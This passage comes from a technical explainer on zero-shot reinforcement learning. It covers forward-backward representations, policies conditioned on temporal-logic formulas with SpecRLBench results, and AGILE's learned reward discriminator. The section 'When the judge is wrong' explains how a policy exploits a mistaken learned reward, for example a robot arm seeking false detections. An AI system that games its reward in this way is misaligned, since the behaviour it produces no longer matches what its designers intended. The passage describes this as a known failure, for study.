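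They also trained agents in a 3D room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one type of object. The test tasks combined these rewards in new ways, some with negative weights, which the agents had never experienced. All the agents did fairly well, but those with successor features did considerably better than networks that simply took w as an input. Adding z = w to the four training policies sometimes made results worse, probably because the network's predictions for the new policy were inaccurate. When training covered a wider range of z, using z = w alone nearly matched generalised policy improvement.

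### Learning the features as well

So far someone has had to choose the features, and a poor choice rules out many goals. If the only feature in the corridor is the cell number, the weights can express "the further right, the better" or the opposite, but not "stop at cell 5". One feature per cell would allow every reward, but it would require as many features as there are states.

Some choices of features need fewer of them, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) show with a ring of cells in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*. If the ends of the ten-cell corridor are joined, each cell s can have two features, cos(36° × s) and sin(36° × s). To send the agent to cell 3, the designer uses the features of cell 3 as the weights. The reward is then 1 in cell 3, 0.81 in cells 2 and 4, and −1 in cell 8 on the far side, so the agent takes the shortest route to cell 3. The same two features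 are enough for all ten targets.

*Forward-backward representations*, or FB, learn suitable features from the environment. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start with the *successor measure*, M(s, a, s′), which is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after action a in state s. For one policy in the corridor it has 200 entries, and each policy has its own. FB approximates all of them as a product of two networks:

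M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

F, the forward network, describes where policy z leads from s. B, the backward network, describes s′ as a destination, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which s′ occurs. Since an action's value is the sum over s′ of M(s, a, s′) r(s′), it follows that

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average over the training data of r(s) B(s)

The *task vector* z_r condenses the whole reward function into d numbers, where d is the output size of the two networks. Training needs no rewards:

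1. Draw a random task vector z. Its policy always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
2. Draw a recorded step from s to s′, and an unrelated state u.
3. Adjust F and B so that the predicted visits to u from s equal the visit at the next step, if s′ is u, plus γ times the predicted visits to u from s′.
4. Repeat with other steps and task vectors.

Given a reward function, the agent calculates z_r and uses it both to select a policy and to evaluate that policy. The selected policy always takes the best action according to its own values, so it is optimal. Therefore, if the product reproduces M exactly, FB gives an optimal policy for every reward function.

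To see how labelled states become a task vector, suppose d = 2 and a user provides rewards for four equally common states.

| State | B(s) | Reward | Reward × B(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −3 | (3, 3) |

The average of the last column is (1, 2). If F for this task vector is (4, 1) for left and (1, 3) for right, the values are 6 and 7, and the agent goes right. With successor features, the agent would instead fit the weights to the rewards by linear regression, which here also gives (1, 2).

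Some commands need no labelled states. To reach a target g, the agent uses the task vector B(g). To reach the nearer of two targets, it uses B(g₁) + B(g₂). To reach g while avoiding h, it uses B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets the size of the penalty.

### Zero-shot results

Touati and Ollivier first compared FB with goal-conditioned deep Q-networks on reaching targets in mazes, with a simulated arm, and in the game Ms. Pacman. With a large enough d, FB matched them. The same FB agents could also avoid forbidden areas or go to the nearer of two targets, which the Q-networks could not do without retraining. The evidence for these abilities is a set of example routes, not a success rate.

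In a broader test in 2022, Touati and colleagues trained FB and ten versions of successor features on recordings without rewards, then gave them 13 tasks. In one environment, the agents had to reach targets in a maze. In the others, simulated bodies had to walk, run, jump or flip, and the agents received 10,000 states labelled with rewards. The researchers compared these agents with TD3, a standard algorithm that trained separately on each task with the same recordings and full rewards. Over all tasks and three sets of recordings, FB reached 81% of TD3's score. The best successor features, which came from a mathematical analysis of which states lie close together, reached 74%. The other features gave inconsistent results.

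More recent results are less favourable to FB. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, reimplemented seven methods and compared them in ten domains. FB succeeded in 25% of attempts at OGBench's large ant maze and 2% of attempts to move a single cube. Zheng and colleagues suspect part of the problem is a circular dependency, since F determines the policies, and the policies determine what F should predict. Even in an environment with three states, FB had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

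Their simpler version, *one-step FB*, learns successor measures only for the recorded behaviour, then improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. Its errors almost vanished in the three-state environment. It averaged higher than FB in eight of the ten domains, though most of the differences were small. The largest was with a simulated four-legged robot, which scored 645 instead of 246. A single round of improvement may not be enough when the recorded behaviour is far from what the new reward requires.

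Researchers also don't agree on how to learn the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results from features that merely help predict the next state's features, provided an extra training term keeps them from all becoming alike. In the 2022 test, a similar method without that term was among those with inconsistent results.

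### Simulated humanoids

Researchers call large agents of this kind *behavioural foundation models*. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained one called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 23 moving parts (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). Random exploration with such a body mostly produces falls, so they added recordings of human motion, which show body positions but no actions or rewards.

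Their method, FB-CPR, converts each motion clip into a task vector by averaging B over the clip's frames. A second network learns to distinguish the states in the clip from those that the policy for that vector visits, and the policy earns a bonus for states that look like the clip. This bonus steers the policies towards human-like movement while FB continues to train them for other rewards. The finished model can convert a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to follow into a task vector. Tirinzoni and colleagues found it competitive with methods trained for specific tasks and better than earlier unsupervised methods. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds another humanoid controller on the same algorithm.

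### Can such an agent follow any reward?

The guarantee for every reward requires training data that covers the whole environment. An agent trained on recordings without jumps can't be expected to jump, even if the user describes the reward precisely. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that with poor coverage, FB tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest. Coverage also matters for interpreting the 81% result, because TD3 was limited to the same recordings and scored poorly on some of them.

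The task vector also has to be large enough. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. That is 20 for the corridor, but infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer numbers, the predicted values will always be badly wrong for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had noted that a finite vector loses information and expected the loss to affect fine detail most. In a small maze with d = 25, their agent often stopped right next to its goal.

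The ring shows how a reward can disappear. Its two features can express any single target, but the features of cells 3 and 8 are opposites, so the task vector for "3 or 8, whichever is nearer" is (0, 0) and the agent has no preference between any two actions. FB likewise treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Rescaling or mixing the features doesn't help, since *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that the resulting policies depend only on the features' *linear span*, the set of all their weighted sums. A possible solution, described in *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), is to use a first, rough task vector to adjust the features used to calculate a second one. In theory, two such levels are enough to represent any reward.

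Some failures come from the way the agent fits the reward. Suppose a single feature equals 2 in nine ordinary states, where the reward is 0.1, and 1 in one goal state, where the reward is 1. Linear regression gives the feature a weight of 0.076. The agent then predicts a reward of 0.15 in the ordinary states and only 0.076 in the goal state, so it avoids the goal. A negative weight would fit the rewards badly but would rank the goal state above the others.

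In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the task vector to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones, while keeping it close to the regression result. This improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and 18 of 20 tasks with simpler bodies. With FB, success in the large ant maze rose from 52% to 64%, but fell from 52% to 46% when the recordings were short. Because the method changes no network weights, the gains suggest that the networks had already learned better policies than the usual task vectors selected. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) finds a related problem: the inferred reward is often spread so thinly that states near the goal barely stand out. Training the features to use fewer non-zero numbers helped in almost every domain.

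Finally, the reward can depend only on what B receives as input. For Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave B just the character's position, which made learning easier. That agent can accept any reward based on the character's position, but not one based on how many dots remain. Similarly, *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that B in BFM-Zero takes only the humanoid robot's own joints and body parts, so a user can't express a reward for moving a cube, opening a door or pressing with a certain force.

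The claim that an agent can follow "any reward" is therefore accurate only for an ideal representation. A real agent can follow a reward if its features represent that reward well, the reward depends on things its backward network takes as input, and its training data supports the behaviour needed.

### Rewards compared with target states

Even with these limits, a reward function can express much more than one target state. Every row of the table uses the ring except the one about running.

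| Command | One target state | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Reach 2 or 8, whichever is nearer | No | Yes |
| Reach 8 but avoid 6 | No | Yes, as a penalty |
| Keep running at 3 metres per second | No | Yes, if the state includes speed |
| Visit 2, then 8 | No | Only if the state records whether the agent has visited 2 |

The extra flexibility has disadvantages when the user only wants to reach a target. In the large ant maze, FB scored 25% in Zheng and colleagues' implementation and 52% in Tu and colleagues' implementation before they applied their correction. HIQL, which accepts only target states, scored 91% there. Someone also has to supply the reward, either as a formula or by labelling states, whereas a target can be a single photograph.

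A penalty is also weaker than a prohibition. Suppose the agent starts in cell 5 of the ring, earns 1 for arriving at cell 8 and loses λ for entering cell 6. The direct route takes three steps and is worth 0.729 − 0.9λ, while the detour takes seven and is worth 0.478. The agent avoids cell 6 only if λ is more than about 0.28, and this threshold depends on the starting cell.

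## Tasks written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express prohibitions and ordered tasks that are awkward to write as reward functions. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

An LTL formula combines *propositions*, which are statements that are true or false at each step. Suppose a wheeled robot drives around a floor with coloured regions. The propositions g, b and y are true when the robot is in a green, blue or yellow region, respectively.

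| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ | Not | ¬g: the robot is not in green |
| ∧, ∨ | And, or | b ∨ y: it is in blue or yellow |
| F | Eventually | F y: it reaches yellow at some point |
| G | Always | G ¬g: it never enters green |
| U | Until | ¬g U b: it reaches blue and stays out of green until then |

The command "avoid green until blue, then reach yellow" becomes

¬g U (b ∧ F y)

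The sentence is slightly ambiguous about when the ban on green ends. In the formula, it ends when the robot reaches blue, so the robot may cross green on its way to yellow. A user who wants the ban to continue until the robot reaches yellow can write ¬g U (b ∧ (¬g U y)). Formulas can also describe tasks without an end. For example, G F b ∧ G F y requires the robot to keep returning to both blue and yellow forever.

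### How the command changes during an episode

The robot should head for yellow only after it has been to blue. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, handle this by updating the command instead of giving the policy a memory. After each step, a detector reports which propositions are true, and a procedure called *progression* replaces the formula with the part that remains. The rule for "until" is

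prog(φ₁ U φ₂) = prog(φ₂) ∨ (prog(φ₁) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂))

When the robot enters blue, both b and ¬g are true, which leaves F y ∨ (¬g U (b ∧ F y)). Any route that satisfies the right-hand option also reaches yellow, so the formula simplifies to F y. A whole trip might look like this:

| Step | Location | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain floor | ¬g U (b ∧ F y) |
| 2 | Yellow | ¬g U (b ∧ F y), because yellow doesn't count before blue |
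| 3 | Blue | F y |
| 4 | Green | F y, because the ban is over |
| 5 | Yellow | True: the task is complete |

If the robot had entered green at step 2, the formula would have become "false", and no later action could have made the attempt succeed.

Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that with progression, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and formula. The agent therefore practises with a command that changes during the episode, though by a fixed rule rather than a user's choice. It learns to head for yellow from wherever it reached blue, but it gets no practice at abandoning yellow for green halfway there.

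An *automaton*, which works like a flow chart, can track the same progress. The chart for this task has four boxes: "start", "blue reached", "done" and "failed". From "start", entering blue leads to "blue reached" and entering green leads to "failed". Each step towards "done" is a *reach-avoid* subgoal, first "reach blue, avoid green" and then "reach yellow". For endless tasks, researchers use a *Büchi automaton*, in which a run succeeds if it returns to an accepting box infinitely often.

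### What five methods show the policy

Researchers disagree about how much of the task a policy should see. The table follows the example through five methods.

| Method | Policy's command at the start | Command after blue |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The formula ¬g U (b ∧ F y) | F y |
| GCRL-LTL | Blue | Yellow |
| RAD-embeddings | The whole flow chart, as a list of numbers | The rest of the chart, as a list of numbers |
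| DeepLTL | Blue avoiding green, then yellow | Yellow |
| GenZ-LTL | Blue avoiding green | Yellow |

LTL2Action feeds the formula's grammatical structure to a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between symbols. Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrain this network on a game with no physical environment, where it makes one proposition true each turn and has to satisfy a formula as quickly as possible. Their agents then handled formulas up to three times larger than those in training.

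*Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) presents GCRL-LTL, which trains a policy to satisfy one proposition at a time. At run time, a graph search over the automaton chooses the order of targets. A threshold rule steers the robot away from forbidden regions as it drives, but the search does not account for those regions when choosing a plan.

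*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD-embeddings. A graph network converts the task's automaton into 32 numbers, and a program updates the automaton after every step. Automata can express some tasks that LTL can't, such as toggling a light switch an even number of times. However, combining ten simultaneous tasks, each with a four-state automaton, into a single automaton could require 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore give the network the ten small automata, linked by an "and".

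Their network also learns the logic before the policy learns to move. It trains on chains of reach-avoid subgoals in which a program has randomly redirected some arrows to vary the charts. Without this pretraining, policies barely learned their tasks. With it, a policy trained only on single-stage tasks, up to five at once, completed about 90% of tasks from a much broader range that included tasks with several stages. The network had already trained on charts with several stages, so these were new only to the policy.

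DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, turns the automaton into a list of subgoals. For the example, it works as follows:

1. A program searches the automaton for routes to success. Here it finds one, with blue as the target and green to avoid, followed by yellow as the target with nothing to avoid.
2. A recurrent network reads this list from the end to the beginning, because the earliest subgoals matter most for the next action.
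3. The policy drives towards blue, taking into account that yellow comes next.
4. When the robot reaches blue, the program searches again from the new box, and the list shrinks to yellow.

In training, the agent is given a random list and receives a reward of 1 for completing it or −1 for entering something it should avoid. The lists grow longer as the agent improves. If a formula allows several routes, the agent uses a learned value function to choose among them. Suppose the task is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and a blue region blocks the way to green. The agent should choose yellow, even if green is closer.

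GenZ-LTL shows the policy only the current subgoal, not the rest of the list. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) train the policy on single reach-avoid subgoals, giving the agent a new random one each time it completes one. In the example, the policy gets "reach blue, avoid green" without being told that yellow comes next.

The method also treats avoidance as a hard constraint. To see why this matters, suppose a risky route to blue takes 10 steps and enters green one time in ten, at step 5. A safe route takes 20 steps. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a discount of 0.94, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.539 − 0.1 × 0.734 ≈ 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the safe one. An agent that maximises this reward takes the risk. GenZ-LTL instead estimates the worst violation that will occur on the way,

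V_h(s) = max over t of h(sₜ)

where h is above zero only in forbidden states. Wherever a safe route exists, the policy must keep V_h at or below zero, and it maximises reward only within that limit. Where a violation is unavoidable, it minimises V_h. In practice, the algorithm enforces the limit through a penalty whose weight it learns separately for each state, so the constraint is a training objective and not a guarantee.

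GenZ-LTL can also simplify the robot's observations. Suppose the robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour. For the subgoal "reach blue, avoid green and magenta", a program passes on the blue readings as "target" and merges the green and magenta readings as "danger". If green is 3 metres ahead and magenta is 5, the merged reading is 3. The policy's input doesn't include the colours, so "reach yellow, avoid blue" becomes the same kind of problem. This works only if the observations divide neatly by proposition and the sensors all work in the same way.

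### SpecRLBench

Guo and colleagues published SpecRLBench in April 2026 to compare the methods. It has 19 variants of three basic worlds. In the letter world, the agent moves around a grid where each of 12 letters appears in two random places. In the zone world, a robot drives or walks among coloured regions. In the third, a seven-jointed arm has to reach some coloured regions and avoid others. They trained each method for 15 million steps and averaged the scores over five training runs, with 100 attempts per run.

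Familiar test formulas, such as ¬(a ∨ b) U (c ∧ (¬(d ∨ e) U f)), resemble those in training and have two or three targets. Unseen ones have five targets and deeper nesting. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage in which the robot entered something it should have avoided.

| Method | Letters, familiar | Letters, unseen | Zones, familiar | Zones, unseen | Violations, zones, unseen |
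|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 58% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | 92% | 69% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 84% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 98% | 96% | 1% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to unfamiliar automata and longer sequences of subgoals. But a longer task also gives an agent more chances to fail, even if it understands the formula. The familiar formulas average 2.6 targets. If the chance of failure at each target stayed the same, DeepLTL's 83% in the letter world would fall to 0.83 to the power of 5/2.6, or 70%, over five targets, which matches its score on unseen formulas. The same calculation also fits its result in the zone world.

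The same rough calculation predicts 36% for LTL2Action in the letter world, far above the actual 1%, so that policy does seem unable to use the new formulas. RAD-embeddings fall slightly short of the prediction with letters and well short with zones, where they reach 69% instead of the predicted 85%. GenZ-LTL's advantage over DeepLTL may therefore come mostly from being more reliable at each target, and less from a special ability to handle new formulas.

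The type of formula may partly explain LTL2Action's collapse, which is surprising given its earlier success with larger formulas. When Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL in 2025, LTL2Action did better than DeepLTL on long chains of simple "eventually" targets, but much worse on formulas that nested several conditions.

Further tests in the letter world varied the number of targets from 2 to 10, and success generally fell as the sequences grew. When formulas included a choice of targets, agents often needed fewer steps, but LTL2Action and DeepLTL succeeded less often, perhaps because the extra options made the formulas less familiar. When formulas listed more letters to avoid, violations rose substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL. Its violation rate stayed the lowest, but its success rate declined.

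Violations are a bigger problem in endless tasks, where the agent must stay safe for much longer. In one group of letter-world tasks, the agent must keep visiting five letters without ever touching six others. GCRL-LTL touched a forbidden letter in 56% of attempts, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. The comparison leaves out LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings, which can't represent endless tasks.

The benchmark also includes regions that move, overlap and separate again. Success fell and violations rose with these regions, and also when the robot had more complicated legs or wheels or received camera images instead of distance readings. Because all these tests used familiar formulas, the declines reflect difficulty with movement and perception more than with logic. A policy that has learned to drive around a stationary green region may fail to avoid one that drifts into its path.

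GenZ-LTL's strong results on SpecRLBench need some caution, since the same four researchers designed both. The benchmark also separates observations about propositions from the rest, which suits the way GenZ-LTL simplifies observations. In a smaller test in 2025, the researchers put the forbidden region directly between the robot and its target. The hard constraint improved safety without the simplified observations, and adding them improved performance further. But the tasks had only two subgoals, so the test doesn't show how much each part contributes on long formulas.

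### Why a smaller command helps, and what it costs

Shorter commands leave fewer possibilities to cover in training. With 12 letters, there are 12 × 11 = 132 subgoals that name one letter to reach and another to avoid. If each step can use any of these, there are 17,424 sequences of two subgoals and about 40 billion sequences of five. A policy that sees the whole sequence can practise only a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest. If the policy sees only one subgoal at a time, it can practise all 132, and even a formula with ten targets contains no new kinds of subgoal. GenZ-LTL also simplifies the observations, which makes all 132 subgoals versions of a single problem.

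A small command is not enough to keep the success rate high. GCRL-LTL's policy is also given one target at a time, yet its success rate in the zone world fell from 85% to 63%. It lacks the hard constraint and often takes long routes, which leave less time for later targets.

A policy that sees only its current subgoal can't plan for the next one. Suppose an agent stands in cell 5 of the corridor, cells 3 and 8 are blue, and cell 9 is yellow. The task is to visit blue and then yellow. If the agent sees only "blue", it goes to cell 3, which is closer, and needs 2 + 6 = 8 steps in total. If it also knows that yellow comes next, it goes to cell 8 and needs only 3 + 1 = 4. Yalcinkaya and colleagues built a small grid with the same structure, in which methods that plan one subgoal at a time can't tell which of two orange squares is better. Their policy, which sees the whole task, quickly learned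 the shortest route.

In Jackermeier and Abate's experiments, this kind of short-sightedness may have slowed GCRL-LTL considerably. On one letter-world formula, it and DeepLTL both succeeded in every attempt, but GCRL-LTL took about 26 steps on average and DeepLTL about 9. GenZ-LTL is also short-sighted, but its successful attempts on unseen letter formulas in SpecRLBench were slightly shorter than DeepLTL's (13.1 steps against 14.3). It seems to save more steps by moving efficiently to each target than it loses by sometimes choosing the wrong one.

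Choosing a poor target would do more harm in a world where choices are hard to reverse. If a one-way door closed behind the agent at cell 3, going there first would make yellow unreachable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL can fail in this way on a solvable task. In the letter and zone worlds, the agent can usually go back after a poor choice, so the benchmark is a weak test of foresight.

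GenZ-LTL can recover when a subgoal turns out to be impossible. If the agent spends much longer on a subgoal than any subgoal took at the end of training, a program switches it to another subgoal that the formula allows. In one test, the robot had to avoid yellow and reach either magenta or a place that was both blue and green. The blue and green regions were closer than magenta but did not overlap, so the second option was impossible. Policies from the other methods tended to get stuck there, while the GenZ-LTL agent switched subgoals and went to magenta. The command changes in the middle of the attempt, but a timer triggers the change and the agent must still avoid yellow.

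### Where the propositions come from

All five methods need a *labelling function*, L(s), which returns the propositions that are true in each state. In a simulator, a program can calculate these from the positions of the robot and the regions. A physical robot has to work them out from its sensors, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method.

Mistakes can be serious because progression cannot undo them. Suppose a detector wrongly reports blue in 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After the first false report, the formula becomes F y, the ban on green disappears, and the robot may drive through green without having reached blue. The policy would be following its current command correctly, so more training would not fix the problem. One possible safeguard is to require several reports in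 a row before updating the formula.

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the link between formulas and raw observations. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) also addresses this link, using recordings of robots at work. Its method learns how to perform basic behaviours and what outcomes they produce. At run time, an automaton arranges these behaviours in orders that did not occur in the recordings. This suits propositions such as "the drawer is open", which describe a result without indicating how to achieve it. The new commands can use only behaviours that the robot has learned.

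New propositions are harder to handle than new formulas. If a user adds purple to the zone world, a policy trained on four colours may have no input for it, and Guo and colleagues list adaptation to unseen propositions as an open challenge. Part of the problem is to process a formula that contains an unfamiliar symbol. For this, *Names Don't Matter* (2026) proposes a transformer designed so that the names of symbols make no difference, and tests it on LTL among other domains. For such a network, ¬g U (b ∧ F y) and ¬p U (q ∧ F r) have the same structure.

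The agent must also recognise purple in the world, which it can't learn by rearranging symbols. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations might help, because the policy receives only "target" and "danger" readings. A new purple sensor that worked like the others could supply the "target" readings without changing the policy, much as a mask can mark an unfamiliar object for a robot arm. But someone would still have to build that sensor, or train a detector that connects the word "purple" with the robot's observations.

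## Instructions in natural language

Unlike an LTL formula, an instruction in natural language doesn't come with exact rules for checking whether an agent has satisfied it. If a user tells an agent to "put the red circle above the blue square", it is unclear whether the circle must touch the square or can be anywhere higher up. Someone or something has to settle this before a training algorithm can reward the agent.

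The agent also has to connect language with behaviour, including wordings and combinations it has never practised. If it can follow "put the circle above the square", it should also be able to follow "stick the round block on top of the square one" and "put the triangle above the square".

### Learning to judge success

A designer can write a program to check whether an agent has followed each kind of instruction, but this gets harder as the range of instructions grows. For example, "Build an L shape from red blocks" can be satisfied with the L in many positions and orientations. Relabelling past attempts with sentences doesn't avoid the problem, because a person or program still has to describe each attempt correctly.

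Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, introduced AGILE, a method that learns the reward from examples of finished tasks. Each example pairs an instruction with a picture of a state that satisfies it, and does not show how to get there. The method trains two networks. The policy chooses actions, and a *discriminator*, D(c, s), estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. Training repeats these steps:

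1. The policy receives an instruction and acts on it.
2. After each action, the discriminator scores the new state. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm stores the states the agent visited, with their instruction, as examples of failure.
4. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these failures and the supplied examples of success.
5. The policy trains on the rewards from step 2.

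The discriminator minimises

L = −E[log D(c, g)] − E[log(1 − D(c, s))]

where g is a state from the supplied examples and s is a state the agent visited. A score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss for a supplied example but 2.3 for one of the agent's own states.

Step 3 causes trouble once the agent becomes competent, because the algorithm then labels many successful states as failures. The discriminator learns to reject them, and the policy gets worse. To prevent this, AGILE ranks the agent's states by their scores and discards the highest. The best version kept only the lowest-scoring 25%. In versions that kept more, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

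Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a grid of 25 cells with coloured blocks that the agent could carry. The 990 instructions, written in a simple formal language, told the agent to put a block or itself next to something, on a given side, or to be in the same cell as a block. The researchers defined "above" as immediately above, and AGILE had to learn this from the examples. It succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. The same learning algorithm learned more slowly when given the true rewards, although it reached 99.9% when it also had to predict upcoming rewards. AGILE needed more than 100,000 examples for its best results and reached only 60% with 8,000.

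When the researchers held out 10% of the instructions, AGILE did as well on them as on the rest. However, "red circle north of blue square" means the same as "blue square south of red circle", and every instruction in the set has an equivalent of this kind. If the researchers chose the held-out instructions at random, about nine in ten had their equivalent in training. The test therefore measures how well AGILE handles new phrasings more than how well it handles new goals.

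In a harder task, the agent had to arrange four blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct outcomes in total, and no one wrote a reward program. People judged 200 attempts and found that the agent built the right shape in 58%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the grid held just those four blocks, but in only 24% when it also held four blocks of another colour.

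### Keeping the judge when the world changes

The discriminator sees states but not actions, so it learns which states satisfy an instruction, while the policy learns how to reach them. This is useful when the environment changes. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares impossible to move. An agent told to put a red square above a blue circle could still succeed by moving the circle underneath, but its policy had learned to carry the square. Success on instructions that mentioned red squares fell from 98% to 52%.

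The meaning of "above" had not changed, so the old discriminator could still evaluate the results. The researchers froze it and continued to train the policy on its rewards, without any new examples. Success rose to 69.3%, recovering only about a third of the lost performance. In Schaul and colleagues' terms, the agent faced a new task with an old goal, and it could keep its knowledge of the goal while learning new behaviour.

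### When the judge is wrong

A policy trained on a learned reward will exploit any mistake that increases its reward. If the discriminator wrongly accepts a red circle anywhere in the top row as "above the blue square", the policy may learn to carry circles to the top row. Shahriar and colleagues' robot arm similarly learned to seek out false detections.

AGILE has a partial defence, since the states that the policy exploits go into the store of failures. If few of the supplied examples look like these states, the discriminator learns to reject them and the reward disappears. But the rule that discards high-scoring states weakens this defence, because wrongly accepted states also have high scores. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too many states can remove the most informative failures. Freezing the discriminator removes the defence, because it can no longer learn to reject states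 that the policy newly exploits.

Early in training, the discriminator's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on how many states the algorithm discarded. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the easy rewards from these false positives helped the policy get started, which could explain why it learned faster than with true rewards. At its best, the discriminator was 99.5% accurate.

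Users can also judge success themselves. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi had people guide an agent through a card-collecting game and press a button for good or bad while it acted. Their algorithm matched each button press to an action, allowing 0.2 seconds for human reaction time. An action without feedback could take the reward of an action up to eight steps later. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%, though about 7% of the rewards were wrong. Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the agent's accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points, and users' adaptation to the agent could not explain the improvement.

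### New combinations of familiar words

Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks can combine words systematically without a mechanism designed for it. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues tested a fairly ordinary network, with no text pretraining, in a simulated 3D room. In the first and last tests in the table, the room contained two objects, so a random choice would be right half the time.

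| Training | Held-out instructions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Find every object, lift some | Lift the others | Nearly 100% |
| Lift every object, put some on a bed or tray | Put the others there | Over 90% |
| Find every object, and "find not X" for 6 objects | "Find not X" for other objects | 40% |
| The same, with "not" for 40 objects | "Find not X" for other objects | 60% |
| The same, with "not" for 100 objects | "Find not X" for other objects | 78% |

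When trained on only six objects, the agent did worse than chance on "not". If told to find something that was not a box, it was more likely to go to the box. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not X" as a list of the other training objects, which would not help with an object outside the list. With more examples, a general rule became more useful than a list.

The agent's viewpoint also affected its success. In a smaller version of the putting task, the agent learned to put three objects on a bed and was then tested on putting seven others there that it had only lifted. It succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room but only 40% of the time in a grid world seen from above. Centring the grid view on the agent and letting it scroll raised success to 60%. In a centred view, an object one step to the left looks the same wherever the agent is, so the agent has less to learn about each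 position.

Other researchers built dedicated tests. BabyAI (2018) uses automatically generated instructions in a grid world to study how much training an agent needs. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced gSCAN in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. In gSCAN, a model receives a command and a grid, and outputs a sequence of actions. The test sets require different kinds of new combinations. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of these test sets and beat more specialised designs. Many of the transformer's remaining errors came from combining words, regardless of what was in the grid, and it needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

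Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023), in *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, did find that special machinery helped. Their agent worked in a simulated kitchen and followed descriptions written by people, such as "Move the knife near the table and slice the apple". They tested it on two kinds of new combination. In one, the agent had put a potato in a pan and an apple on a plate, and then had to put a potato on a plate. In the other, it had sliced apples and picked up lettuce, and then had to slice lettuce.

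The agent used attention to pick out the words relevant to its current step. It then scored each interaction as a sum:

Q(interaction, object) = score of the interaction + score of the object

Suppose an agent scores actions and objects separately and adds the two scores. If the current instruction is "slice the lettuce", it might score "slice" 0.5 and "pick up" 0.1, and the lettuce 0.4 and the apple 0.1. Slicing the lettuce then has the highest total, 0.9, even if the agent has never done it. An agent that learns a separate value for each pair of action and object would have had no practice with this pair.

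| Agent | Familiar tasks, new descriptions | New pairs of objects | New pairs of action and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 65% | 26% | 13% |
| Gated attention, an earlier method | 85% | 66% | 34% |
| New agent with a separate value for each pair | 85% | 44% | 34% |
| New agent with added scores | 87% | 94% | 91% |

The two agents in the bottom rows differ only in how they score interactions, so the sum accounts for most of the improvement on new combinations. The test was small, with five held-out tasks of each kind in a single kitchen. The agent also had a perfect object recogniser and earned a reward for each correct interaction, which signalled when to move on to the next step.

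### New wordings for familiar tasks

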